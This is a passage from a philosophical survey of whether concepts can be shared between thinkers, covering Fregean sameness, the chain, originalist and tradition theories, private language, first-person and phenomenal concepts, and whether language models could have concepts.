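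Memory can also link thoughts. If someone sees Hume signing copies of the *Treatise* and later remembers this, she knows she is thinking of the same book.

Onofri requires knowledge because a belief about reference can be true by luck. In another of Loar's examples, Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Smith then says "He is a stockbroker", meaning a man on television. Jones thinks Smith still means the man on the train. The man on television happens to be the man on the train, so Jones is right about whom Smith means, but he hasn't understood Smith.

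Linking as defined so far can't be sameness, because it isn't transitive. If *x* is the same as *y* and *y* is the same as *z*, then *x* is the same as *z*. But suppose that A knows only that Superman is Clark, C knows only that Superman is Kal-El, and B knows both. A's thought may be linked to B's, and B's to C's, while A and C have no idea that they are thinking of the same person. Onofri therefore also allows indirect links. In his final version, two thoughts *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ are the same if and only if there is a chain

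*t*ₐ, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, *t*ᵦ

in which each thought is linked to the next. This allows a whole community, and even its descendants, to share a thought through chains of conversation and memory.

### Where the chains lead

However, a chain of communication can start with one of a confused person's thoughts and end with a different thought of theirs. In Bourdoncle's example, P is rational but doesn't know that "London" and "Londres" name the same city. He believes that Londres is pretty and that London isn't. He tells Q in French that Londres is pretty. Q, who is bilingual and knows that both names refer to the same city, tells R in English that London is pretty. R, who speaks only English, then tells P that London is pretty, and P fully understands R but disagrees.

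At each step the speaker and the listener know that they mean the same city, and Q and R remember what they heard. So a chain runs from P's thought that Londres is pretty to his thought that London is pretty, and by Onofri's criterion they are the same thought. But P rationally accepts one and rejects the other, so by the Fregean constraint they are different thoughts. Onofri added indirect links to make sameness transitive, but those links bring back the original conflict.

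Bourdoncle's repair is to count a chain only if each thinker's thoughts in it are all linked for that thinker. The chain from P through Q and R and back to P no longer counts, so P's two thoughts remain separate.

This satisfies the Fregean constraint but gives up transitivity, which Onofri introduced the chains to secure. The part of the chain from P's French thought to R's thought contains only one of P's thoughts, so it counts, and the two thoughts are the same. R's thought is also the same as P's English thought, because they are directly linked. Yet P's French and English thoughts are not the same. Bourdoncle also worries that thoughts shared in this sense may be an artificial construct that explains nothing. The direct link already accounts for successful communication, and the restriction serves only to keep confused people's thoughts apart.

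### Is this publicity at all?

Valente and Verdejo argue that relationists can't avoid this trouble. Peter, a character they adapt from Saul Kripke, hears a man called Saul talk about Paderewski, an accomplished pianist, and on another occasion about Paderewski, a former prime minister of Poland. Peter believes no politician is a good musician, so he concludes there are two Paderewskis. Saul knows there is only one. Peter's pianist concept and his politician concept are different, because he can rationally believe that one Paderewski has musical talent and the other has none. But an ordinary, successful conversation connects each of them to Saul's single concept. If both were the same as Saul's, they would be the same as each other.

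Some relationists accept that sharing a concept isn't transitive. Simon Prosser compares this to Derek Parfit's view that a person can survive without remaining strictly identical to anyone. Valente and Verdejo object that this gives up much of the purpose of publicity, because sameness of concepts could then fade along a chain of people, just as similarity does. A person might share all her concepts with one neighbour, who shared all of his with the next, yet have none in common with the rest of the town.

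Samuel Cumming tries to keep transitivity by requiring that symbols in two minds match one to one. Peter then shares neither of his two concepts with Saul, who has only one. But suppose Paderewski himself overhears some friends say that tonight's pianist isn't as good as Paderewski. Being modest, he decides they must mean another man of that name. He now has two concepts where his friends have one, so by Cumming's rule he no longer shares with them the concept he has always had of himself, which is hard to believe.

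Valente and Verdejo also argue that people with no connection to each other can share concepts. They imagine that Atlantis existed and that its inhabitants disappeared without trace, having never met anyone from elsewhere. The Atlanteans could still have disagreed with the rest of the world about morals or the nature of things. If disagreement requires shared concepts, they shared some with the rest of the world. They presumably also had basic concepts such as FOOD or TRIANGLE.

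This counts against Onofri's criterion, which says that thoughts are the same *only* if a chain connects them. It doesn't refute his version of publicity, which covers only people who communicate and individuals who remember. Bourdoncle raises the same problem with two strangers, one in Paris in 1886 and one there in 2020, who both think that 2 + 2 = 4. He suggests that a relationist could treat linking as sufficient for thoughts to be the same, but not necessary. That seems sensible, but something else must then explain what the Atlanteans shared with everyone else.

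Their remaining objection is about explaining behaviour. Someone with a meeting at noon looks at the clock, sees that it is noon and starts to run. Her concepts NOW and NOON are connected in every way a relationist could require, so a relationist should count them as the same concept. But it is hard to explain why she runs without mentioning that she thinks the meeting is *now*. Relationists could treat words like "now" and "I" as a special case, but Valente and Verdejo think that other concepts may also affect what people do in distinctive ways.

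Valente and Verdejo suggest that theories of concepts should pay more attention to each concept's own nature, particularly the condition something must meet for the concept to refer to it. The Atlanteans could have shared this condition with other people without ever meeting them. But Valente and Verdejo don't claim that this solves the whole problem, since people may think of things so differently that they rarely share the condition either. In his thesis, Valente finds that publicity conflicts with several plausible principles and, like Duhau Girola, concludes that it must be rejected.

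### Concepts with a common origin

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye's theory, originalism, makes sharing a concept much easier. They hold that two concepts are the same if and only if they have the same originating use, the use that introduced the concept. The person who introduces a concept doesn't rely on any earlier use of it, while later users recognise that others already use the concept and intend to use the same one. Later users' beliefs don't affect which concept they are using.

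On this theory, Burge's patient has the concept ARTHRITIS, whatever he believes about his thigh, because he got it from other people in a chain going back to its introduction. The astronomer has two concepts of Venus because HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS originated in different uses. So Sainsbury and Tye can explain both how people with different beliefs communicate and the best-known example of the Fregean constraint. Cappelen and Deutsch's anarchist, who refuses to defer to anyone, would be a harder case for them, since they make deference a condition of acquiring a concept from others.

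Peter is another problem for originalism. Both of his uses of "Paderewski" go back to the same origin, so by the originalist rule he has one concept, and he both believes and disbelieves the same thought. Originalists can reply that he isn't irrational, since he can't tell that he is using one concept both times, but then the Fregean constraint isn't true in general. The Atlanteans also remain a problem, because if they introduced a concept of food independently, it was a different concept from everyone else's.

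Originalism also separates a concept from its meaning, so a concept can stay the same while its reference changes. MEAT once applied to anything edible and now applies only to flesh, but Sainsbury and Tye think it has been the same concept throughout. Valtonen (2026) considers this an advantage for conceptual engineering, the project of improving concepts by changing their meanings. If a concept's identity depended on its meaning, anyone who changed its meaning to improve it would end up with a different concept from the one ordinary people use.

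In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a more dramatic change, in what "Madagascar" refers to. It was originally a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied it to the island, and later speakers followed him. Evans used the case to argue against the theory that a name refers to whatever it named at the start of its chain of uses. Sainsbury and Tye avoid his objection because they hold that the start of the chain fixes only the concept's identity, and that its reference can change. On their account, Polo acquired the local people's concept because he meant to use it as they did, and its reference later changed to the island.

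The originalist view has awkward results. Suppose that Adam, a local man of Polo's time, believed that Madagascar was not an island. He was right, because he was thinking of a place on the mainland. Someone today who says that Madagascar is an island is also right. On the originalist view, they use the same concept and one denies exactly what the other affirms, yet they don't contradict each other. Sameness of concept therefore doesn't explain contradiction in this case, although it was supposed to.

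The report "Adam believed that Madagascar is not an island" would also have to be true, since he had the thought that these words now express. Yet it makes him sound ignorant of geography. Sainsbury and Tye noticed this problem and suggested that having the same thought guarantees a true report only if the thought's content has also stayed the same. By a thought's content they mean the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Critics reply that this condition is too weak. If Adam believed that Madagascar was Zanzibar, his thought was true in no possible world, because neither the place on the mainland nor the island could have been Zanzibar. The thought's content is therefore the same whichever place it is about, so on Sainsbury and Tye's proposal the report that Adam believed Madagascar to be Zanzibar should be true. But he believed this about a place on the mainland and had no view about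 the island.

Ruth Millikan agrees with Sainsbury and Tye that the astronomer makes her mistake because she has two mental words for one planet, not because she grasps two senses. But Millikan denies that people who know the same word therefore have the same concept. In her view, each person's concepts belong to that person alone, and others classify concepts across people rather than identify one person's concept with another's. In the same way, a doctor might classify two patients' livers as healthy without supposing that they share a liver.

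Fodor would have called such a class a type, which people can share. But there are many ways to classify concepts, such as by what they refer to, by the words that express them or by their role in reasoning. If Millikan is right, we can ask whether Peter's and Saul's concepts are alike in one of these respects, but there is no further fact about whether they are *really* the same. This view fits the difficulties the other theories run into. It is less clear that it leaves enough for logic, where we need to know whether two people contradict each other.

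### Keeping track of a topic

Schroeter and Schroeter begin with logic. They appeal to shared concepts to account for reasoning that lasts for days or involves several people, and they take concepts to be ways of keeping track of a topic. They don't think communication requires shared concepts, and they cite a 2022 paper in which Onofri himself, with Valente, argued that people can understand each other without exactly matching contents.

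Suppose a woman sees a photograph of Emmanuel Macron in his office. She wonders whether he is shorter than Napoleon, notices a novel on his desk and remembers that he married his drama coach. All these thoughts seem to her to be about one man. This seems obvious without any reasoning, and she can't imagine it being false while she is thinking in this way. No evidence she could give for it would be more certain than the claim that Macron is Macron. The Schroeters call this the appearance of *de jure* sameness. If she instead concluded that Macron was the Emmanuel she had known as a child, she wouldn't have this appearance, because she could sensibly doubt her conclusion.

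The Schroeters suggest that the brain produces this appearance automatically, by storing information in something like a file. Memory connects a person's file to its earlier stages, and conversation connects it to other people's files, because hearing "Macron" brings up the listener's own file. They call the resulting chains, which run through a community and into its past, representational traditions. Their theory is relational, like Onofri's, but the connections are automatic appearances, not beliefs about what anybody's thoughts refer to.

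A chain isn't enough, however. For two tokens to belong to the same concept, in the strict sense that logic needs, they must meet three conditions:

1. A continuous tradition connects them.
2. The users' understanding and history don't differ so much that no single interpretation could fit both tokens.
3. The purposes of the tradition require all its tokens to refer to the same thing.

To find out what a tradition refers to, one has to ask what purposes it has served and what would serve them best. People who disagree about free will, for example, may differ over whether the main purpose of calling actions free is to explain them causally or to assign praise and blame. They can still share the concept because they are trying to make sense of the same tradition, so they can disagree even about what free will is without talking about different things.

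In the Madagascar case, an unbroken tradition connects Adam to modern speakers, but no single place fits both his use and theirs. The Schroeters therefore divide the tradition and count two concepts, one for the place on the mainland and one for the island. Here the theory explains why Adam and a modern speaker don't contradict each other. Where a name's reference drifts slowly, no particular day marks the boundary between the old concept and the new. The Schroeters compare their theory to the ideal gas laws, which describe real patterns even though they falsely assume that molecules are points that don't interact.

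Dividing traditions can imply that someone has made a logical mistake he couldn't have detected by thinking. Suppose a man once saw the singer Luciano Pavarotti floating in a lake. Years later, without his knowledge, somebody moves him to a planet exactly like Earth, where he eventually sees Pavarotti's double floating in a hotel pool. He concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. According to the Schroeters, he is using two concepts and has made this kind of mistake. Prosser and François Recanati avoid this result by letting the reference of the old memory change, but then the memory is no longer a true belief about the man in the lake. The Schroeters would rather preserve what he learned. In their view, concepts set a standard for how people should correct their thinking over time. They allow that those who want to explain how a person actually reasons may do better to count his mental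 files.

Peter's case is a problem for this account too, because both of his files belong to the public tradition about Paderewski and meet all three conditions, so both should contain the same concept as Saul's. The Schroeters accept that this objection is compelling. They reply that Peter hasn't fully mastered the public concept, because he doesn't see that what he learns about the pianist bears on the politician. They say the theory needs a further condition to exclude such cases, but they don't formulate it. Without it, their account seems better at explaining how people argue about a common topic than at sorting the thoughts of someone confused about it.

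The table compares what the theories imply about Peter, who thinks that there are two Paderewskis, and Saul, who knows that there is one.

| View | Are Peter's two concepts the same? | Does Peter share a concept with Saul? |
|---|---|---|
| Holism | No | No, because their other beliefs differ |
| Duhau Girola | No | No, but their concepts can be similar enough for conversation |
| Onofri's indirect links | Yes, by way of Saul | Yes |
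| Bourdoncle's repair | No | Yes, both of Peter's are the same as Saul's, so sameness isn't transitive |
| Originalism | Yes, because they have one origin | Yes |
| Millikan | No, he has two mental words | No, but all three can be classified as concepts of Paderewski |
| Schroeter and Schroeter | No | Not fully, because Peter hasn't mastered the public concept |

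## Whether a concept can belong to only one thinker

Peter and Saul both think about Paderewski, and the dispute is over whether they do so with the same concept. Other concepts may have only one owner, or none. If Millikan is right that each person's concepts belong to that person alone, every concept is like this. Philosophers who believe in shared concepts have three separate questions to answer:

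- Can a concept exist that nobody has?
- Can a concept belong, as things stand, to just one thinker?
- Can there be a concept that only one thinker could *ever* have?

Only a yes to the last question would show that some concepts can't be shared. All three questions are about concept types, because a concept token always belongs to just one thinker.

### Concepts that nobody has

Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, asks whether concepts exist *ante rem*, *in rebus* or *post rem*, terms from the medieval debate about universals. Roughly, an *ante rem* concept exists whether or not anyone thinks with it, an *in rebus* concept exists only in the thinkers who have it, and a *post rem* concept is a product of their thinking.

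Christopher Peacocke thinks there are concepts that nobody will ever have, and concludes that concepts aren't mental representations. Margolis and Laurence replied that he had confused types with tokens, as they thought Frege had. Glock thinks Peacocke's conclusion follows from his premise, because if concepts exist independently of thinkers, they must be types, and so can't be particular items in anyone's mind. But Glock rejects the premise that a concept can exist if no thinker ever uses it, although he accepts a similar premise about properties.

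Glock says this in a footnote and doesn't argue for it there. Elsewhere in the paper he calls it plausible, but not obvious, that a type owes its existence to its tokens. That would support his view, since a concept without tokens would then not exist. Frege would have disagreed. Skiba explains in *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts* that Frege's theory includes many thoughts that are too boring for anyone ever to have, but excludes thoughts that nobody *could* have.

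If a mathematician defined a new kind of number and died before telling anybody, Peacocke would say that she discovered a concept that already existed, while Glock would say that the concept didn't exist until she thought of it. This difference matters little for sharing, because on both views other people could have had the concept too.

### Concepts that only one person has

Her case also shows that a concept can belong to only one thinker, because for a while nobody else had hers. Inventing a concept takes no special talent. Law (2004), in *Five Private Language Arguments*, imagines a prisoner who secretly puts an exclamation mark in his diary on each day when he sees a rat in his cell. Nobody else knows what the mark means, but he could explain it to his jailers at any time. If neural networks have concepts at all, a concept that only one network has so far would be in the same position.

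However, the mathematician and the prisoner both learned to think among other people. A harder case is a person who has been alone since birth and makes up signs for his own use. Philosophers call him a lifelong Crusoe. Suppose he scratches one mark on trees whose fruit he can eat and another on trees whose fruit made him ill. If he puts the first mark on a poisonous tree, he has made a mistake, and he may discover it when the fruit makes him ill. It is hard to describe what he is doing without saying that he has a concept of edible fruit.

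The best-known reason for doubting this comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. All his answers fit addition, but they also fit a strange function that Kripke called "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a man who has used the word "plus" before now works out 68 + 57. Kripke argued that no fact about the man, taken by himself, settles whether he should answer 125 or 5 to be faithful to what he meant by "plus" in the past. Kripke read Wittgenstein as concluding that we can say someone means addition only because a community accepts his answers as passing its tests. This community view seems to leave a lifelong Crusoe, someone who has always lived alone, with no rules to follow, and so with no concepts that he could apply wrongly. Kripke allowed that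 we can say Crusoe follows rules if we take him into our own community and judge him by our tests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* objects that Kripke relies on a conception of facts that Wittgenstein rejected. It also suggests that both sides may be partly right. Chess is essentially a game for two, but a person can play against himself, as long as nobody takes this for the standard case. Similarly, language could be essentially social and still allow for a solitary speaker as an exception.

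Kripke's problem is serious, but it doesn't show that Crusoe could have a concept no one else could have. If the strict community view is right, he has no concepts of this kind while he is alone. If it is wrong, a visitor who watched him and ate the fruit could learn what his marks meant. So other people could come to share whatever concepts he has, even though no one else has them yet.

### Wittgenstein's diary

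In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked about a language that nobody but its speaker *could* understand, because its words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. The prisoner's code isn't such a language. Law traces the idea to a picture of the mind as a room that only one person can look into. John Locke seems to have accepted a similar picture, since he held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, which are hidden from everyone else. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that the argument against such a language applies to whatever a person thinks with, even if that isn't a language, so it bears on concepts too.

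In section 258, someone wants to keep a diary about a sensation that comes and goes. He writes "S" in a calendar on every day when he has it. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A sign has a meaning only if some uses of it would be correct and others incorrect.
2. The diarist can't express a definition of "S". All he can do is concentrate on the sensation and write the sign.
3. Doing this gives "S" a meaning only if it makes him remember the connection correctly in future.
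4. But he has no criterion of correctness.
5. So "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that nothing is right or wrong here.
6. So "S" has no meaning and expresses no concept.

Few people dispute the opening premise. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* illustrates it with the word "table", which is a word rather than a squiggle because some uses are clearly right and others wrong. Most of the dispute is about how Wittgenstein gets from the fourth step to the fifth.

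On the most popular reading, the diarist's problem is that he can't check his memory. He can only compare it with other memories, which Wittgenstein likened to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. But he may have remembered correctly even if he can't check, so the argument needs another premise. One such premise is verificationism, the principle that a statement is meaningful only if someone could verify it, which would make "I have used 'S' correctly" meaningless. Few philosophers now accept that principle, and Law adds that the diarist does have an indirect check. He could memorise pairs of letters and colours from a card and then test himself. If he does well, he has some reason to trust his memory about "S".

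Other defenders, including Glock and David Pears, need only the weaker principle that someone can follow a rule only if it is possible to check whether he does. Pears compares the diarist to a marksman who glimpses the target before he fires and never sees it again. Pears thinks nothing such a man did could count as exercising a skill.

Law intends his prisoner as a counterexample. The prisoner wrote no key to his code, so if he later wonders whether the mark stood for days with rats or days without, he and everyone else may have nothing to consult. Yet he has been following a rule, and he would be making a mistake if he marked a day without rats. One could reply that the prisoner might have written a key, whereas the diarist never could have. Law thinks this reply is ad hoc. If a check doesn't need to exist, he sees no reason why it should matter whether one could have existed.

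This is a good answer to the readings that rest on checking, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the passage differently. On its reading, the problem is that the diarist may never have given "S" a meaning in the first place, not that he might forget it. Suppose someone points to a red pencil and says "tove". The word could name that pencil, pencils in general, wooden things or a shade of red, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Concentrating on a sensation doesn't settle what "S" means either, because the sensation resembles others in many ways and nothing determines which resemblances count. The prisoner is better off because he already had the concept of a rat when he chose his mark.

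Law replies to this kind of argument too, by pointing out that the first speakers started a language without earlier words to make clear what they were pointing at. They must have done it in some way other than by defining words, and he asks why a private language couldn't start in the same way. The likely answer is that early speakers, like the lifelong Crusoe, lived in a world that didn't depend on their impressions, so there was something for them to get right or wrong. Law grants that the inner world may lack what is needed, but he thinks nobody has shown that it does. Wittgenstein's defenders seem to have the stronger case to the extent that nobody has explained how "S" could get a meaning, though this doesn't prove that it couldn't.

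Wittgenstein also considered what would happen if "S" did have a use. Suppose the diarist finds that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can then use the sensation to tell that his blood pressure has risen, and "S" can mean something like "the sensation of rising blood pressure". But other people can understand that meaning, so the language is no longer private.

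Even if Law is right that the diarist has a concept, it doesn't follow that nobody else could have it. Law notes that other people can't have the diarist's particular sensations but may have ones exactly like them. A stranger might have the same kind of sensation and group its occurrences in the same way. Each would then have a token of the same type of concept, although neither could ever find out. They could share the concept without being able to communicate it. To rule the stranger out, the diarist would have to stipulate that "S" applies only to *his own* sensations, and then the thought of himself would make the concept private.

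### Dr Lauben's thought about himself

Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), says that each person thinks of himself in a "special and primitive way" in which nobody else thinks of him. His example is Dr Gustav Lauben, who thinks that he was wounded. If Lauben's thought is based on this special way of thinking of himself, only Lauben can grasp it. To tell others, he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp too, such as "he who is speaking to you at this moment".

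The Fregean constraint gives some support to the idea that a thought about oneself is special. Lauben might see a bleeding man in a mirror and think "that man is wounded" without realising that he is looking at himself. He could rationally accept this thought and reject the one he would express with "I am wounded", so they are different thoughts. Only the second would make him shout for help on his own behalf.

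John Perry held that private thoughts go against the spirit of Frege's theory, in which thoughts are common property. Gareth Evans saw no conflict. He held that a thought can be objective even if only one person can think it, because an objective thought is one that exists and is true or false whether or not anyone thinks it.

Skiba finds a worse problem for Frege. Suppose Lauben and his acquaintance Leo Peter each have a private sense of "I". On Frege's account, any senses of the right logical types combine into a thought. So Lauben's sense of "I", the sense of "is taller than" and Peter's sense of "I" form a thought that Lauben is taller than Peter. If a thought is private whenever one of its parts is, only someone who was both Lauben and Peter could grasp this one. No such person exists, so nobody can grasp it, which contradicts Frege's view that every thought can be grasped.

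Skiba's solution is to deny that a thought has one fixed set of parts. Frege himself took "A is heavier than B" and "B is lighter than A" to express the same thought, although the sentences divide it differently. Skiba suggests that Lauben's "I am wounded" and Peter's "you are wounded", said to Lauben, also express one thought. Lauben can grasp it through his private sense of "I", and Peter through the public sense of "you". On this view, all thoughts can be shared even though some senses can't.

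This avoids the unthinkable thought, but it raises other problems for Frege. If Lauben said "you are wounded" to the man in the mirror without realizing the man was himself, he could believe it and still deny that he himself was wounded. By the Fregean constraint these are two thoughts, but Skiba's proposal seems to make them one. It also leaves Lauben with a sense that nobody else can grasp, which is a concept only one thinker could have if concepts are senses.

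Another reply is that Lauben's way of thinking of himself is not his alone. Colin McGinn noticed that Frege's remark can mean either that each person has a different special way of thinking of himself, or that there is a single special way in which each person thinks of himself and nobody else. On the second reading, Lauben and Peter both have this way of thinking, and it presents Lauben to Lauben and Peter to Peter. Peacocke's work suggests defining it by the rule that it refers to whoever is doing the thinking. Each person's first-person concept would then be a different instance of one shared type, much as everyone uses the same word "I" to talk about a different person.

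Only Lauben can use this type to think about Lauben. Peter can think about Lauben as "you" or "that doctor", and he can think about himself as "I", but he can't think about Lauben as "I". No amount of information about Lauben would change this. Peter may know well what Lauben is thinking and why he is shouting, so the limit doesn't come from Lauben's mind being hidden from him.

Whether Lauben has a concept that nobody else could have depends on whether two people can have the same concept when it refers to a different thing for each of them. It is natural to say that they can if the aim is to explain behaviour. "People who think they are wounded call for help" is true of both Lauben and Peter because they think of themselves in the same way. But when Lauben thinks "I am wounded" and Peter thinks "I am not wounded", they don't disagree, so it is natural to say that they have different concepts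 if the aim is to explain contradiction. Theories of concepts usually assume that one notion of sameness can explain both behaviour and contradiction, and here no single notion does. If a concept must refer to the same thing for everyone who has it, first-person concepts are the most convincing example of concepts that can't be shared.

Elizabeth Anscombe would have objected to how this question is framed. According to Haddock's *I am NN*, the point of Anscombe's essay "The First Person" is that nobody can understand what they express with "I" as a way of thinking of an object, one that amounts to knowing which object it is. If she was right, Lauben has no special way of picking himself out, and so no private one. Someone who accepts this still has to explain what a person understands when he uses "I".

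### Mary and the colour red

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything science can teach about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. One day she leaves the room, sees something red, and seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that she learns a new fact, and that this fact cannot be physical because she already knew all the physical facts.

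Many physicalists answer that Mary gains a new *concept* of something she already knew about. They call it a phenomenal concept, one that picks out a kind of experience directly, from the point of view of someone who has had it. People usually acquire such concepts by attending to an experience, and keep them afterwards, so a coffee drinker can think about the taste of coffee in this way long after the cup is empty. If these philosophers are right, Mary couldn't have had the concept in her room, however much she read. Locke and Hume made similar claims about people born blind or deaf.

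If a thinker must have seen red to have the phenomenal concept of red, the concept still wouldn't be private, since everyone who has seen red could have it. Only thinkers with the right sort of experience could share it, and even that limit may not be strict. Michael Tye, when he still defended phenomenal concepts, allowed that brain surgery or a miracle might give someone the concept without the experience. David Papineau has also suggested that the need for experience may be contingent.

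In 2009 Derek Ball and Tye, who had changed his mind, separately argued that Mary had the concept all along. They relied on Burge's arthritis case. It is easiest to follow with an invented word, "red\*", which people use for what it is like to see red. ("Red" itself won't do, because it describes tomatoes, and Mary already understood the phrase "what it is like to see red".) The argument is then:

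1. Burge's patient has the concept ARTHRITIS despite his mistake, because he defers to people who understand it better.
2. Mary can learn "red\*" in her room, talk about red\* with people who have seen colours, and defer to them in the same way.
3. So she has the concept that they express with "red\*".
4. So having this concept doesn't require having had the experience.

Ball and Tye add that it is implausible that "red\*" expresses one concept before Mary's release and another after it. If Mary predicts in her room that she will never experience red\*, she will surely say afterwards that she was wrong. But if the concepts were different, what she thinks afterwards wouldn't contradict her prediction. Colour-sighted people also don't notice any such ambiguity in their own words. Originalism, the theory that Tye later developed with Sainsbury, seems to support the same conclusion, since Mary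 means to use a concept that others already have.

Bénédicte Veillet replied in 2012 with the case of Annie, a novice astronomer who has the concept HESPERUS. Someone tells her only that "Phosphorus" is another name for Hesperus. She can now use the name in conversation, but it is more natural to say that she is expressing the concept she already had than that she has acquired PHOSPHORUS. Similarly, Mary may use "red\*" to express a descriptive concept, such as the kind of experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes. Mary's prediction would still be wrong, because both concepts refer to the same experience. Colour-sighted people notice no ambiguity because they rarely have reason to use the descriptive concept.

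Veillet shows that one can consistently say Mary has two concepts, though this doesn't refute the view that she has one. The strongest objection to Ball and Tye seems to be that Burge's patient already understood a lot about arthritis, and deference only made up for a gap in his understanding. If he hadn't even known that arthritis was a disease, people would hesitate to say he had the concept.

Unlike Mary, Alice has seen colours all her life, but she sometimes takes orange for red. She may also misjudge which of her experiences are red\*, and accept correction from a friend with a better eye. She can reasonably be said to share his concept, partly because she defers to him. But Alice has her own memory of what seeing red is like to correct, and Mary has no such memory. Alice can sensibly wonder whether red\* is really what other people call "red\*", but Mary can hardly wonder this, because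 that description is all she has to go on.

A defender of Ball and Tye could point to Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech and still meant elms by "elm". Mary knows far more about red\* than he knew about elms. This shows that her word refers to the right experience, but not that she thinks of that experience as others do, and the Fregean constraint suggests that she doesn't. Suppose the first thing she sees when she leaves the room is a plain red card, with nothing to indicate its colour. She can attend to her experience and wonder whether it is red\*. She now has two ways of thinking about one kind of experience, and she can rationally doubt that both are about the same kind. Ball and Tye can insist that the old way is enough for having the concept, but they would still need a name for what she gains on her release.

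On either view, more than one thinker can have the concept. If Ball and Tye are right, anyone who can join in the conversation can have it, whatever they have experienced. If their opponents are right, a thinker also needs the experience, or at least something that serves the same function. Suppose that only one animal, the last of its species, could sense magnetic fields and had a concept of what that was like. On the second view, no human could get the concept from books, but another animal with the same sense could have it.

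## Whether having a concept requires being a person

A lifelong Crusoe is at least a candidate for having concepts. Some philosophers think that a neural network isn't, because having a concept takes something that only persons have. The objection has this general form:

1. Having a concept requires a certain capacity.
2. Only persons have that capacity.
3. Neural networks are not persons.
4. So neural networks don't have concepts.

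The word "person" could mean two things here. If it means a human being, the third premise is obviously true, but someone who accepts the second has to explain why only human beings could have the capacity. If it means anything that can reason, talk and answer for what it says, the second premise is easier to believe, but nobody can know that networks are not persons without first finding out whether they can do these things. Mentioning persons therefore adds nothing to the argument, which is really that concepts require a capacity networks lack.

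Philosophers disagree about which capacity that is. Their accounts are easiest to compare on the same cases: a thermostat, a parrot that says "red" when it sees red things, a dog, a two-year-old child and a current language model (a network trained first to predict text and then to answer people).

### Davidson on thought and language

Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that this gives them the concept CAT. In his essay "The Emergence of Thought", he wrote that a creature has the concept only if it can make sense of misapplying it, that is, of judging something to be a cat when it isn't. It also needs many beliefs about what cats are, although there is no fixed list of them. So only creatures with beliefs have concepts, and in "Rational Animals" he argued that only creatures with language have beliefs:

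1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

By having language he meant being able to interpret other speakers, not just to produce words.

Davidson's main example is a dog that Norman Malcolm described. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, but Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree. For anyone who really has beliefs, believing that the cat went up that oak is different from believing that it went up the oldest tree. He agreed that people explain dogs' behaviour quite well by attributing beliefs to them. But someone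 who knew nothing about missiles might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane.

Davidson supported the first premise by appealing to surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised only if he notices that his belief was false, and noticing this requires a belief about a belief. The second premise rests on what Davidson called triangulation. When a dog salivates at the sound of a bell, it could be responding to the bell, to the vibrating air or to its own nerve endings. Davidson thought that nothing determines which until a second creature reacts to both the bell and the dog. To have the *concept* of a bell, a creature must also know that someone else has the same object in mind, and for this the two must communicate. They needn't speak the same language, so long as each can interpret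 the other. On his view, a person who had never communicated with anybody would have no thoughts at all.

Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy objects that Davidson's argument shows at best that a thinker must be *able* to triangulate, not that it must already have done so.

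Young children pose more problems for his argument. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, points out that two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", yet most developmental psychologists believe that children don't understand false beliefs until about age four. If that is right, children have beliefs before they have the concept of belief, and the first premise is false. Other psychologists think that better tests reveal this understanding in infants who can't yet talk, which would make the second premise false.

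Davidson could answer that he meant something less demanding, such as grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies replies that this doesn't need language either. In Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and a long look may not show that an infant has noticed anything about its own beliefs. But if comparing an expectation with what happens is enough, even a program that predicts the next frame of a video could meet the condition.

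Davidson's condition excludes the thermostat, the parrot and the dog. He said that one could train a mouse with the right vocal cords to say "cheese" without its understanding the word, and that infants produce their first words the same way. A two-year-old who talks in sentences is somewhere between producing words like this and thinking, and he complained that we have no vocabulary for half-formed minds. He declined to decide whether "all that prevents computers from being rational is their genesis". But he thought that a computer's answers alone can't show that it means anything, because an interpreter must also see which things in a shared world cause those answers. This counts against a model that only exchanges text with people, and less clearly against one that discusses photographs with them or works beside them in a robot's body.

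### Brandom's commitments

Robert Brandom sets a different test, which he developed from the work of Wilfrid Sellars. In Brandom's view, to have a concept is to know, in practice, what follows from applying it and what it follows from, so it is impossible to have only one. A parrot can sort red things from others as reliably as a person, and a thermostat can do the same with temperatures. Even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings, in a way, by rusting in some and not in others. But Brandom says in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that the parrot lacks the concept RED because it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured".

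It seems that a network could learn this much, but Brandom also thinks that a speaker who makes a claim undertakes a commitment. To know what she is doing, she must know what else the claim commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it (Brandom 2018). If she says that a ball is red all over and then that it is green, others can hold her to both claims and demand that she give one up. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, adds that on this picture speakers are also bound by how they repair or withdraw what they said. On Brandom's view, then, a creature has a concept only if it can make claims it is answerable for, and can give and ask for reasons for them.

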